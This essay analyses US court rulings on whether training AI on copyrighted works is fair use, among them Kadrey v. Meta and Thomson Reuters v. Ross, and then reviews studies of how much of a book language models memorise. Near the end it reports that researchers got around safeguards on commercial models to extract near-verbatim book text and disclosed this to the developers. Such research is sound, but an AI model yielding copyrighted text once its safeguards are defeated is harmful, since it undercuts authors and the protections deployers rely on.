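Judge Chhabria was openly torn at the hearing, which lasted more than two and a half hours. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's AI Model Leaves Judge Twisting Over Market 'Obliteration'* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I've twisted myself into a pretzel." He said he did not understand how it could be fair use to build a product that could "obliterate" the market for the original works. But he spent over an hour asking the authors' lawyer, David Boies, whether they had raised this theory or offered enough evidence for it, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports. Boies answered that Meta bore the burden of proof and that the point was in Spulber's report, and he mentioned testimony that Llama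 could imitate some of the authors' styles. The judge told Boies that he seemed to be asking for speculation about the market for Sarah Silverman's memoir, according to RNZ.

Eight weeks later he ruled that Spulber's few pages raised more questions than they answered. He listed what was missing:

- The authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, or soon would be able to. The books on Amazon might have come from other models.
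- They had not analysed the markets for their own books. Nobody had explained whether the AI-written books competed with Silverman's memoir, Matthew Klam's short stories or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence.
- They had no figures for the effect on sales, now or in the future.
- They had not compared the threat to their sales with the threat they would face if developers could not copy their books.

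Boies's point about the burden of proof had some merit. Judge Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively shown that its copying would cause no future harm. But Meta had offered evidence, and he required the authors to answer it with their own data.

The authors also argued that Judge Chhabria could infer the harm without data, as a federal appeals court in New York had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive had let people download complete copies of books for free, so that court only had to infer that some readers would take a free copy instead of buying one. Judge Chhabria counted five inferences in the case against Meta: that people could use Llama to write competing books, that they would do so, that readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones, that they would buy them instead of these authors' books in particular, and that training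 on copyrighted material made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He thought much of this was likely but would not assume all of it.

Chhabria gave little weight to the sales lost when Meta downloaded the books instead of buying them, because a few lost sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use. He thought the public benefits slightly favoured Meta, since Llama would probably help people create new expression. Meta might also have claimed that Llama would help people with their taxes, but that benefit had little to do with copyright's aims.

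Chhabria admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". The choice of plaintiffs may be part of the reason. He described them as mostly famous fiction writers, and two of the books at issue had won Pulitzer Prizes. He expected dilution to harm well-known authors less than obscure ones, so a writer of little-known biographies or gardening guides would have made a better plaintiff. Better evidence about AI-written romance novels would have strengthened the dilution theory, but it might not have shown harm to a plaintiff like Junot Díaz.

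### The ruling and the prediction

Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of these thirteen authors' books for training was fair use. He added that his ruling "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta's use of copyrighted material for training is lawful, so other authors can still offer the evidence of market harm that was missing in this case.

The thirteen authors also accused Meta of breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by stripping copyright notices and similar information from their books to conceal infringement. In a follow-up order, Chhabria granted Meta judgment on that claim because he had already found the copying to be fair use.

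His predictions about other cases have no such effect, and they vary in strength. On the first page he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will likely be illegal "in most cases". Three pages later he wrote "in many circumstances". In his conclusion he said that plaintiffs "will often win", at least if they have better records on market effects. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported the first version, and Publishers Weekly quoted the last. The version in the conclusion is the most useful guide to his view because it includes the condition that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to meet.

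Even his statement that dilution counts as market harm was arguably unnecessary to the result. He ruled that the authors had not proved dilution, and Meta would also have won if he had ruled that dilution never counts. He did need to reject the licensing theory, since the authors had built most of their market case on it. So the reasoning that decided *Kadrey* helps developers, while the reasoning that authors find most valuable is mainly advice to future litigants. The U.S. Copyright Office describes dilution as "insufficiently pleaded" in the case, which is accurate but incomplete, because he based his decision on the missing evidence.

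He also expected exceptions. A non-profit developer that trained a model for medical research or national security might have a good defence despite some market dilution, and authors whose work faces no serious competition from AI might lose. News publishers, on the other hand, might have a stronger case than the book authors did.

### Whether rulings for authors would stop AI development

Meta argued that the public would suffer if developers could not train on copyrighted text without paying. Judge Chhabria took this to imply that a ruling against Meta would stop the development of language models, and called the idea "nonsense". He wrote that a developer that loses on fair use usually has to pay for permission, and has to stop only if it is unwilling or unable to pay. He added that companies that expect to earn billions or trillions of dollars from their models will find a way to compensate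 authors if they need the books as much as they say.

Meta's own conduct supported his view. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and it had negotiated with several publishers before it turned to pirated copies. Meta found that individual authors usually held the necessary rights. Judge Chhabria expected publishers to acquire those rights and license many books at once, especially if developers had no free alternative. If developers trained only on public-domain books instead, he thought, that would suggest they had exaggerated their need for copyrighted ones. At worst, he expected that developers might progress somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money.

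This answer is convincing for books but less complete for the rest of a model's training data. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects text from websites. Meta had argued that nobody could license every blog post, essay, press release and email in such a collection, or even identify all the owners. Judge Chhabria's reply dealt with publishers and their authors, who are much easier to find. He also said little about authors who might refuse a licence at any price, although all thirteen plaintiffs had said they were open to granting one.

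Licensing would not prevent dilution either. Even if developers paid for the books they trained on, their models could still produce the same flood of competing works. Writers whose books were licensed would at least have been paid, but a new novelist whose work no developer had licensed would face the same competition without being paid.

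## The appeals court that ruled against the developer: Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market harm, but both thought that training a language model was clearly transformative. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the Third Circuit found very little transformative about training a legal search engine, and it ruled for the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

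At oral argument, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the decision under appeal "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion for a panel of three, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On this view, a company that copies a rival's work to build a competing product infringes copyright, even if it uses the copies to train software.

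### How Ross built its search engine

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to apply IBM's Watson computer to a problem in an industry of their choice. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. Their product answered with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are in the public domain.

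Ross first had to train its software to recognise passages that answer a legal question well. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

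The drafters based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises, and the drafters usually graded that passage "great". Ross therefore benefited from the editors' wording and often from their choice of passage.

LegalEase told the drafters not to paste headnotes straight into their questions, but many questions closely resembled them. The real examples are under seal, so Judge Bibas, who heard the case in the trial court, invented one based on a 1991 Supreme Court opinion about originality. His headnote begins "Originality, for copyright purposes, means", and the matching question begins "Does originality for copyright purposes mean". The two are otherwise almost identical, while the Supreme Court's sentence is longer and structured differently.

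Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026), a note by the law firm Stevens & Lee, reports Thomson Reuters's argument that Ross charged less than Westlaw, but Montgomery-Reeves's opinion describes Ross's prices as "in line with" Westlaw's. Ross could take customers from Westlaw at either price.

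### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In 2023 Judge Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial. He left it to a jury to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, which he thought depended on how much they overlapped with the court opinions. He also left fair use to the jury, because Ross might have created "a brand-new research platform" with a different purpose from Westlaw's. He was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data, and whether the public would gain more from protecting the creator or the copier.

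As the August 2024 trial approached, Bibas studied the material more closely and concluded that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial and invited both sides to ask for summary judgment again. He opened his February 2025 opinion by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and reversed himself on originality and fair use.

Bibas's ruling covered only part of the dispute. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes and sought summary judgment on two batches, of 5,367 and 2,830. Bibas left the larger batch for trial. For the smaller one, Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the questions, headnotes and opinions one by one. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, for which he thought no reasonable jury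 could find otherwise.

Both sides then asked for an interlocutory appeal, an appeal made before the case ends. Bibas asked the Third Circuit to decide whether the headnotes and Westlaw's topic index, the Key Number System, were original, and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. Ross never argued in its briefs that the index was unoriginal, so the appeals court did not consider that point.

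### Whether a summary of the law can have an owner

Copyright protects only original works, but the Supreme Court has called the threshold for originality "extremely low". Judge Bibas compared a Westlaw editor to a sculptor. Nobody can copyright a block of marble or the text of a judicial opinion, but a sculptor makes something new by choosing what to cut away. By this reasoning, even a headnote that repeats a sentence from an opinion word for word is original, because an editor chose the sentence.

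Ross argued on appeal that this reasoning makes a sentence copyrightable as soon as someone lifts it out of an uncopyrightable opinion, Law360 reports. This is a good objection to the sculptor comparison, which would let a publisher claim copyright in a judge's own words by selecting them. But it does not undermine the judgment against Ross, because Bibas declined to grant summary judgment on any headnote that copied an opinion verbatim.

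The Third Circuit's reasoning on originality depends more on how editors write headnotes. They had to decide which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point accurately and briefly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's view that these decisions showed "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'".

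Dave Hansen, writing for Authors Alliance, argues that the court got the "merger" doctrine wrong. The doctrine denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the wording would amount to protecting the idea. The objection is serious because, according to the Third Circuit's opinion, Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep a headnote under 800 characters where possible, to include only essential facts, and generally to follow the court's language. These rules leave an editor little freedom in stating a point of law.

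Judge Bibas had rejected the merger defence because "there are many ways to express points of law". He ruled only on headnotes whose wording clearly differed from the opinion's, which gives his reasoning some support because each point of law had at least two possible wordings, the opinion's and the headnote's. But two wordings don't show that there are many, and a rival that wants to state the same rule in one accurate sentence will often end up close to the headnote.

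The Library Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents library associations, made a related argument in a brief to the Third Circuit. It said that nobody can own the holding of a case, and that the headnotes' factual character should decide the fair use question. Bibas had agreed that the headnotes were "not that creative", but he did not think this was enough to make Ross's copying fair use.

### Purpose: what the product does

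Ross's best argument for fair use was that its customers never saw the headnotes. Ross had turned them into numerical data about the relationships among legal words, and used the data only to train its software. Copying at a stage before the finished product is called intermediate copying. The Ninth Circuit had excused it in *Sega* and *Connectix*, the two game-console cases, and Judge Bibas had relied on both in 2023 when he left the first fair-use factor to a jury.

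In 2025 he gave two reasons for no longer following those cases. They concerned computer code, which almost always serves a practical function, and fair use does not always apply to prose in the same way. The copiers also had to copy the code to get at the unprotected ideas inside it, but Ross could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without using Westlaw. Stevens & Lee reports that Thomson Reuters made the same point on appeal, noting that Ross already had a collection of judicial opinions to work from.

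This second reason distinguishes the case from *Bartz*. Anthropic did not strictly need the three plaintiffs' books, but Judge Alsup excused the copying because a language model needs far more text than a company could easily commission. Ross needed about 25,000 questions, and it was already paying lawyers to write them.

After addressing the console cases, Bibas compared the two products. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant opinions, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same. He concluded that Ross's use was commercial and not transformative.

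The Third Circuit was slightly more generous to Ross. In a passage TechSpot quotes, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the intermediate step of training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But because Ross had trained the software to benefit its legal research platform, the court considered the use "minimally transformative at best".

Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of bad faith for getting the content through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Bibas thought a reasonable jury might agree, but he did not need to decide the question because Ross's use was commercial and not transformative, and good faith would not have outweighed that.

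### The nature of the headnotes and the amount copied

Judge Bibas decided the second and third factors for Ross. The second factor, the nature of the work, favoured fair use because writing a headnote takes judgment but less creativity than writing a novel. He added that this factor rarely plays a significant role.

On the amount copied, the judge used the Google Books test, which depends on how much of the copied work reaches the public. Ross won this factor because its users received judicial opinions and no headnotes. Judge Alsup later applied the same test to Anthropic.

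Ross argued that it had taken very little. In its petition for an early appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said that it had trained on 0.076% of the more than 28 million headnotes on Westlaw. It later told the Third Circuit that it had used about 25,000 of them, a slightly higher share, according to Law360. Bibas had already rejected this argument about percentages. The Supreme Court once found that 300 words were the heart of President Ford's memoirs, so several thousand headnotes can be an important part of Westlaw.

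### The effect on Westlaw's market

Judge Bibas gave the fourth factor the most weight and found that it favoured Thomson Reuters. The obvious market was for legal research platforms, where Ross had set out to offer a substitute for Westlaw. He also counted a potential market for data to train legal AI tools. Four months later, both San Francisco judges refused to count lost training licences. Bibas did not think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes. According to the Third Circuit, it had used them to train one, called WestSearch Plus.

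Bibas enforced the burden of proof more strictly than Judge Chhabria did. Ross had to show that these markets did not exist or that its copying would not affect them, and it had not offered enough facts to do so. In *Kadrey*, the authors lost because they had no data to counter Meta's sales study. The facts explain much of the difference. Ross agreed that it competed with Westlaw, and a court can see without expert evidence that a law firm may cancel one research service when it subscribes to another. Chhabria would have had to make five inferences to connect Llama with lost sales of Sarah Silverman's memoir.

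Ross also invoked the public's interest in access to the law. Bibas answered that judicial opinions are freely available and that the public "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". He thought people who build good research tools should be paid for them, because copyright exists to encourage that kind of work.

The three Third Circuit colleagues who reviewed his decision concentrated on purpose and competition. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the hearing on 11 June 2026 asking whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative. Another law firm's note, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, described "meaningful skepticism" that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use.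 The opinion reflected these concerns. Summarising why the use was unfair, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose".

### Why the building codes case did not save Ross

Ross's hopes had risen two months before the hearing, when the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes on fair use in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes* on 7 April 2026. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, UpCodes is a for-profit start-up that republished building codes that some jurisdictions have adopted as law.

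The Third Circuit promptly asked how *UpCodes* affected Ross's appeal. Its 27 April order in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) gave both sides 14 days to respond in no more than seven pages. Ross's lawyer opened the hearing by arguing that *UpCodes* required the court to "summarily reverse" Bibas. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross had also cited a statement by the U.S. Department of Justice, which Thomson Reuters said did not help Ross.

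The argument from *UpCodes* was reasonable. UpCodes had published other people's text, whereas Ross had shown its customers no headnotes. If a company may sometimes publish a protected text in full, training software on a text that stays hidden looks like an easier case for fair use. Both companies were also commercial start-ups working with material closely connected to the law.

By affirming, the panel rejected the claim that *UpCodes* required Ross to win. The best reason for treating the cases differently is the legal status of the texts. Builders have to obey a code once a city has adopted it, so they need to read its exact words. Headnotes aren't binding, and Ross already had the opinions they describe. The uses also differed, since UpCodes gave people access to rules that bind them, while Ross used the headnotes to avoid writing its own training questions for a product that would compete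 with Westlaw.

The two decisions, issued less than six months apart, make it hard to call the Third Circuit hostile to technology companies or fair use.

### What the ruling means for generative AI

Nine days after the ruling, Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance gave the copyright owners' view of its importance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), and there are good reasons to share that view. The Third Circuit looked at the product the training was for, rather than treating training as a purpose in its own right. Judge Alsup had called Anthropic's training transformative partly because the company used books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text. Ross used headnotes in much the same way and still lost the first factor.

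Ross also lost even though the works it copied were not very creative and its software could not reproduce them. Many generative AI companies lack these advantages. Novelists have a stronger position on the second fair use factor than Thomson Reuters did, and a chatbot can sometimes repeat passages from its training data.

Authors Alliance, by contrast, thinks the court did "a disservice to fair use". Several prominent copyright scholars had urged the court to find that training is fair use. *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (Tushnet, 2025) lists Edward Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman as Tushnet's co-authors on a brief making that argument.

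Sag had already criticised Judge Bibas in February 2025 for leaving the line between Ross's tool and generative AI "murky". He pointed out that Bibas had not discussed seemingly comparable uses that also involve copying whole works for a computer to process, such as plagiarism detection and the digitisation of libraries for text analysis. The Third Circuit's approach offers a way to distinguish these uses from Ross's, because lawyers used Ross in place of Westlaw, whereas no one would use a plagiarism detector in place of the essays it stores.

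This suggests that the ruling's reach depends more on competition than on whether a tool is generative. Suppose Ross had used the same memos to train a chatbot that answered legal questions in newly written prose. Law firms would still have used it instead of Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters would have lost the same subscriptions. Ross would have had a somewhat stronger argument that its use was transformative, because the chatbot would have created new expression, but the purpose would still have been legal research. Judge Alsup did not have to consider a generative product that served the same purpose as its source when he distinguished Bibas's ruling.

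Developers can more safely point out that Ross competed directly with the work it copied. People use Claude and Llama for thousands of tasks, and neither substitutes for a particular novel the way Ross substituted for Westlaw. A judge could therefore follow the Third Circuit's approach and still agree with Alsup and Chhabria that training these models on novels is transformative. The same judge would probably be less sympathetic to a company that trained a medical chatbot on a publisher's reference articles and sold it to the publisher's subscribers.

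General-purpose models raise a harder problem when they compete with some of their sources but not others. The same model might answer a legal question that a lawyer would otherwise have researched on Westlaw, then write a birthday poem. Ross sold one product with one purpose, so the court did not have to decide whether a single competing use would make the training unlawful, or how much of the business that use would have to account for.

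The case also did not test Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution. Thomson Reuters faced one rival service competing for its customers, not a flood of machine-written headnotes, which Ross's software could not have produced.

Madigan's warning is therefore sound for companies whose AI products serve the same purpose as the material they trained on, whether or not those products generate new text. It is much weaker for the claims in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where the authors had not shown that anyone was using a chatbot in place of their books.

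### What happens next in the case

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Delaware matters most because many American companies are incorporated there, and copyright owners can usually sue them there.

A jury still has to decide whether some of the copyrights in the 2,243 headnotes have expired. Bibas also left the batch of 5,367 headnotes for trial, along with the question of whether and how Ross used the Key Number System. Ross has gone out of business, so Thomson Reuters may not collect much money even if it wins on every issue.

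Ross can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The ordinary deadline is 28 December 2026, 90 days after the appeals court's judgment, though an extension or a request for the Third Circuit to rehear the appeal could move it.

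## Whether training puts books to a new purpose

Judges Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training a language model on books is transformative. Groups that represent copyright owners think both judges were wrong, and are now trying to persuade Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing copyright claims against OpenAI in New York. On 4 September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked him to reject the fair use defence. OpenAI filed its opposing request, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the same day. In October the Copyright Alliance argued in its brief to Stein that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that having one would not decide the case anyway.

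Whether training puts books to a new purpose affects how much else authors have to prove. Judge Chhabria required stronger evidence of market harm because he found Meta's use highly transformative. In the *Ross* appeal, by contrast, the developer lost partly because Montgomery-Reeves found its purpose too close to Westlaw's.

### Patterns and expression

Developers argue that a model learns patterns in language without keeping the expression that copyright protects. Copyright scholars call this a non-expressive use, which copies a work without passing its expression on to a reader. For example, a linguist who scans ten thousand novels to count how often "whilst" appears has copied all of them, but readers of the count see none of the prose.

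Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) makes one version of this argument. The company describes training on publicly available web data as "a transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. It wants the law to focus on whether a particular output, such as an image or passage, copies an existing work, and to deal with infringing outputs through takedown requests.

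The art student is a poor example of non-expressive use. A student in a gallery studies the brushwork, composition and colours, which are how a painter expresses something. The visit is lawful because looking at a painting makes no copy and copyright does not cover technique. The comparison therefore supports Judge Alsup's view that anyone may learn from a work, but not the claim that the learner does not use its expression.

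The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Meta in *Kadrey*, avoids this problem by comparing training with established kinds of text analysis. It argued in January 2026 that developers copy works "to extract statistical relationships" and that a ruling against them could threaten data mining in science and medicine. Google's head of copyright policy, Roxanne Carter, went further before the UK Parliament, claiming that training on open web content is statistical analysis rather than copying, according to the media trade publication Digiday. Her claim overstates the case, at least for the two San Francisco lawsuits, where neither company denied copying the books. Developers can only argue that they made the copies for a purpose other than conveying what the authors wrote.

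The US government has taken the developers' side. The Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, citing the government's interest in a competitive AI industry. The government wants courts to judge internal training copies separately from what the public receives, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Sag, who has written since 2009 about technologies that must copy works to function, notes that the department makes the "non-expressive use" argument without ever using the term.

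The part of the developers' argument about what the public receives is strong as long as their models' outputs do not repeat the training text. Their other claim, that the model takes only unprotected patterns from that text, is much harder to defend.

### Why developers want books

Copyright owners reply that books are worth copying because of their expression. The evidence in both cases supports them. In his Bartz order, Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly "because of the creative expressions they contained". A Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of".

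Some of a book's value to a developer has less to do with fine writing. One of Meta's experts said that books are "long but consistent", which makes them good for teaching a model to handle a lot of text at once. A model trained this way can work with longer prompts and keep track of earlier parts of a conversation. Keeping style and structure consistent over 300 pages also takes skill, but copyright protects such general qualities less securely than it protects sentences.

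Judge Chhabria accepted the copyright owners' point about expression and still found the training transformative. These positions are consistent, because a copier can want a work's expression and do something new with it. The rap group in *Campbell* chose Roy Orbison's song for its expression, and the Supreme Court regarded parody as a transformative purpose. But a developer that concedes it wanted the books' expression can no longer argue that it took nothing copyright protects, and has to rely on the purpose of the copying.

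An example in Judge Chhabria's order shows how a model that learns patterns can end up copying. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge is the only bridge in the data used to train an image generator. Someone who asks for a picture of a bridge will probably get an orange-red suspension bridge. If the data included thousands of bridges, the model could learn what they have in common. Similarly, a model may learn very general patterns from a million novels, but a "pattern" found in only one novel may be a passage from it.

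### What *Warhol* changed

In *Warhol* (2023), the Supreme Court held that adding a new meaning or message to a work is not enough to make a use transformative, as copiers had often argued it was. The Court asked how much the purpose of the specific use differed from the original's, and weighed that difference against the commercial nature of the copying. Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince looked quite different from the photograph it was based on, but either could illustrate a magazine story about him. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs some other justification.

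The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older fair use decisions that developers cite. This is a fair point against decisions that relied mainly on new meaning, but it is less persuasive against those that relied on a new function, such as search. The Supreme Court did not overrule *Oracle*, which it had decided two years earlier, and both San Francisco judges applied *Warhol* and still found that the purpose of the use favored the developer. Judge Alsup drew from *Warhol* the idea that a fair use can be "orthogonal" to anything a copyright owner could rightly expect to control.

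Developers also benefit from *Warhol*'s rule that courts must examine each use separately, because it lets them defend training separately from the finished model's output. Copyright owners can answer that nobody trains a model for its own sake, and that a court should therefore look at the product, as the Third Circuit did in *Ross*.

The result depends on how broadly a judge describes the product's purpose. Llama's purpose closely resembles a book's if it is to produce text that people read for information or entertainment, but not if it is to edit emails, translate documents and write code. In *Warhol*, the Court could describe the purpose of the magazine licence narrowly because the licence involved one picture and one publication. A developer, by contrast, trains a general-purpose model before anyone knows which of thousands of tasks a user will give it.

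Judge Chhabria considered the whole range of tasks. His approach is probably the best reading of *Warhol* for general-purpose models, because it accounts for what people do with the product without treating one possible use as the only one.

University researchers discovered that larger and more varied datasets produce better models. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* urges courts to also consider whether this academic training had a fair use purpose. That history may help a university that trains a model for research, but it is less useful to a company selling one, because under *Warhol* the same kind of copying can be fair in one setting and unfair in another.

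### Book search and reverse engineering

The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI training, so both sides argue from cases about older technologies. Developers rely mainly on cases about search engines and about reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. The Copyright Alliance told Judge Stein that all of these cases differ from AI training in legally important ways. It had also disputed Meta's use of the reverse engineering cases *Sega* and *Connectix* in a brief to Judge Chhabria (Copyright Alliance, 2025).

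| Precedent | What the copier did | Why it helps developers | How training differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Scanned whole books for a search tool that showed snippets | Copying entire books can be fair if readers get little of the text | The search tool gave people information about books and wrote nothing new |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Made small versions of pictures for image search | Commercial copying of complete works can serve a new function | The small pictures led people to the originals |
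| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) | Copied console software to learn how to make compatible products | Copying at an intermediate stage can be fair even if the final product competes | The copiers wanted functional information, which copyright does not protect |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Reused Java code in a new software platform | Copying can be fair when it gives people a new tool for creating things | The code was functional, and programmers had already learned to use it |

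None of these cases matches the training of a language model, because the model benefits from the expression in books and can also write books. Each line of cases therefore answers only part of the copyright owners' objection.

Book search is still the closer comparison on the question of purpose, because Google copied millions of books in full for a commercial service and won. But it matters a great deal that Google showed people so little of the text. In 2018 the same appeals court ruled against TVEyes, a media-monitoring company sued by Fox News. TVEyes also offered a search tool, but its customers could watch ten-minute clips of the programmes they found, and the court decided that the new search function did not excuse providing that much of the original.

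Developers can rely on the Google decision only if their models keep users from obtaining the books' text as effectively as Google's snippets did. That is a factual question, and researchers have learned much more about it since the two rulings.

### How much of a book a model keeps

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two ideas that lawyers often confuse. For Cooper, a model has memorised a passage if its weights (the numbers it learns in training) contain the passage in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces that passage in its output. Extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract.

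In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could get Llama to reproduce no more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks, as Judge Chhabria defined them) from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests with the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

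Researchers, however, usually treat a match of 50 of a language model's own tokens, about 37 words, as the minimum for showing memorisation, because a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the experts counted tokens in roughly this way, a 60% success rate is good evidence that Llama had memorised parts of the books. This is still compatible with Chhabria's conclusion, because extracting a few dozen words at a time would not be a practical way to read a novel.

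In May 2025, the month of the *Kadrey* hearing, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues published a much larger study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had trained on, to test 14 models that people can download and run themselves. They chose half of the books at random, and the other half included works by the *Kadrey* authors and both popular and obscure titles.

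For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated the test every ten characters through the end of the book, which came to about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities for its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. To check for false positives, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

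The models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. But passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers also got that model to write out nearly the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its opening few words.

The models had barely memorised most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books. In every model tested, the extracted passages covered less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. This does not directly contradict the experts' evidence, because Cooper and colleagues tested models that simply continue text, while Meta had used later training to make its models less likely to repeat books. Their method also requires about half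 of a book as prompts to recover the other half. Still, the result suggests that at least one Llama model had kept more of one plaintiff's work than the court record showed.

The study also raises a problem for Judge Alsup, who excused any copies inside Anthropic's models if training "reasonably required" them. Extracted passages covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% and 6% in models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies may not have trained on the whole book, but the researchers found large differences even for *Harry Potter*, which most of the developers had probably used in full. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text from the training data. A nearly complete copy of a novel therefore looks more like an avoidable side effect of training than something training requires.

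*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later tested four commercial models, which have safeguards of the kind Judge Alsup relied on. The tests took place in August and September 2025 and covered thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so their results do not describe a typical book. They measured how much of each book a model reproduced in order and almost word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words.

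Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced almost all of one other copyrighted book, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers had to get around safeguards to obtain text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. They told the companies in September 2025, and by the end of November Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface.

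These findings weaken the comparison with Google's snippets, though how much depends on how the text was obtained. In the Google case, the court rejected the authors' argument that hackers might break into the company's database and take whole books. A developer could argue that text extracted by researchers who defeat its safeguards should be treated the same way. It would have more trouble explaining why a model reproduced most of a novel when nobody had tried to defeat those safeguards. The *Bartz* authors alleged neither kind of reproduction, so Judge Alsup's decision was sound on the record before him.

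Some published figures need more caution. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave three models further training, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books. Cooper disputes its headline result, that a model could reproduce 85–90% of some books. The measure counted matches of only five words and pooled them from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and the prompts contained summaries of the text the model was meant to reproduce. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorised 20–51% of the book, even though no single output contained a matching passage longer than 20 words.

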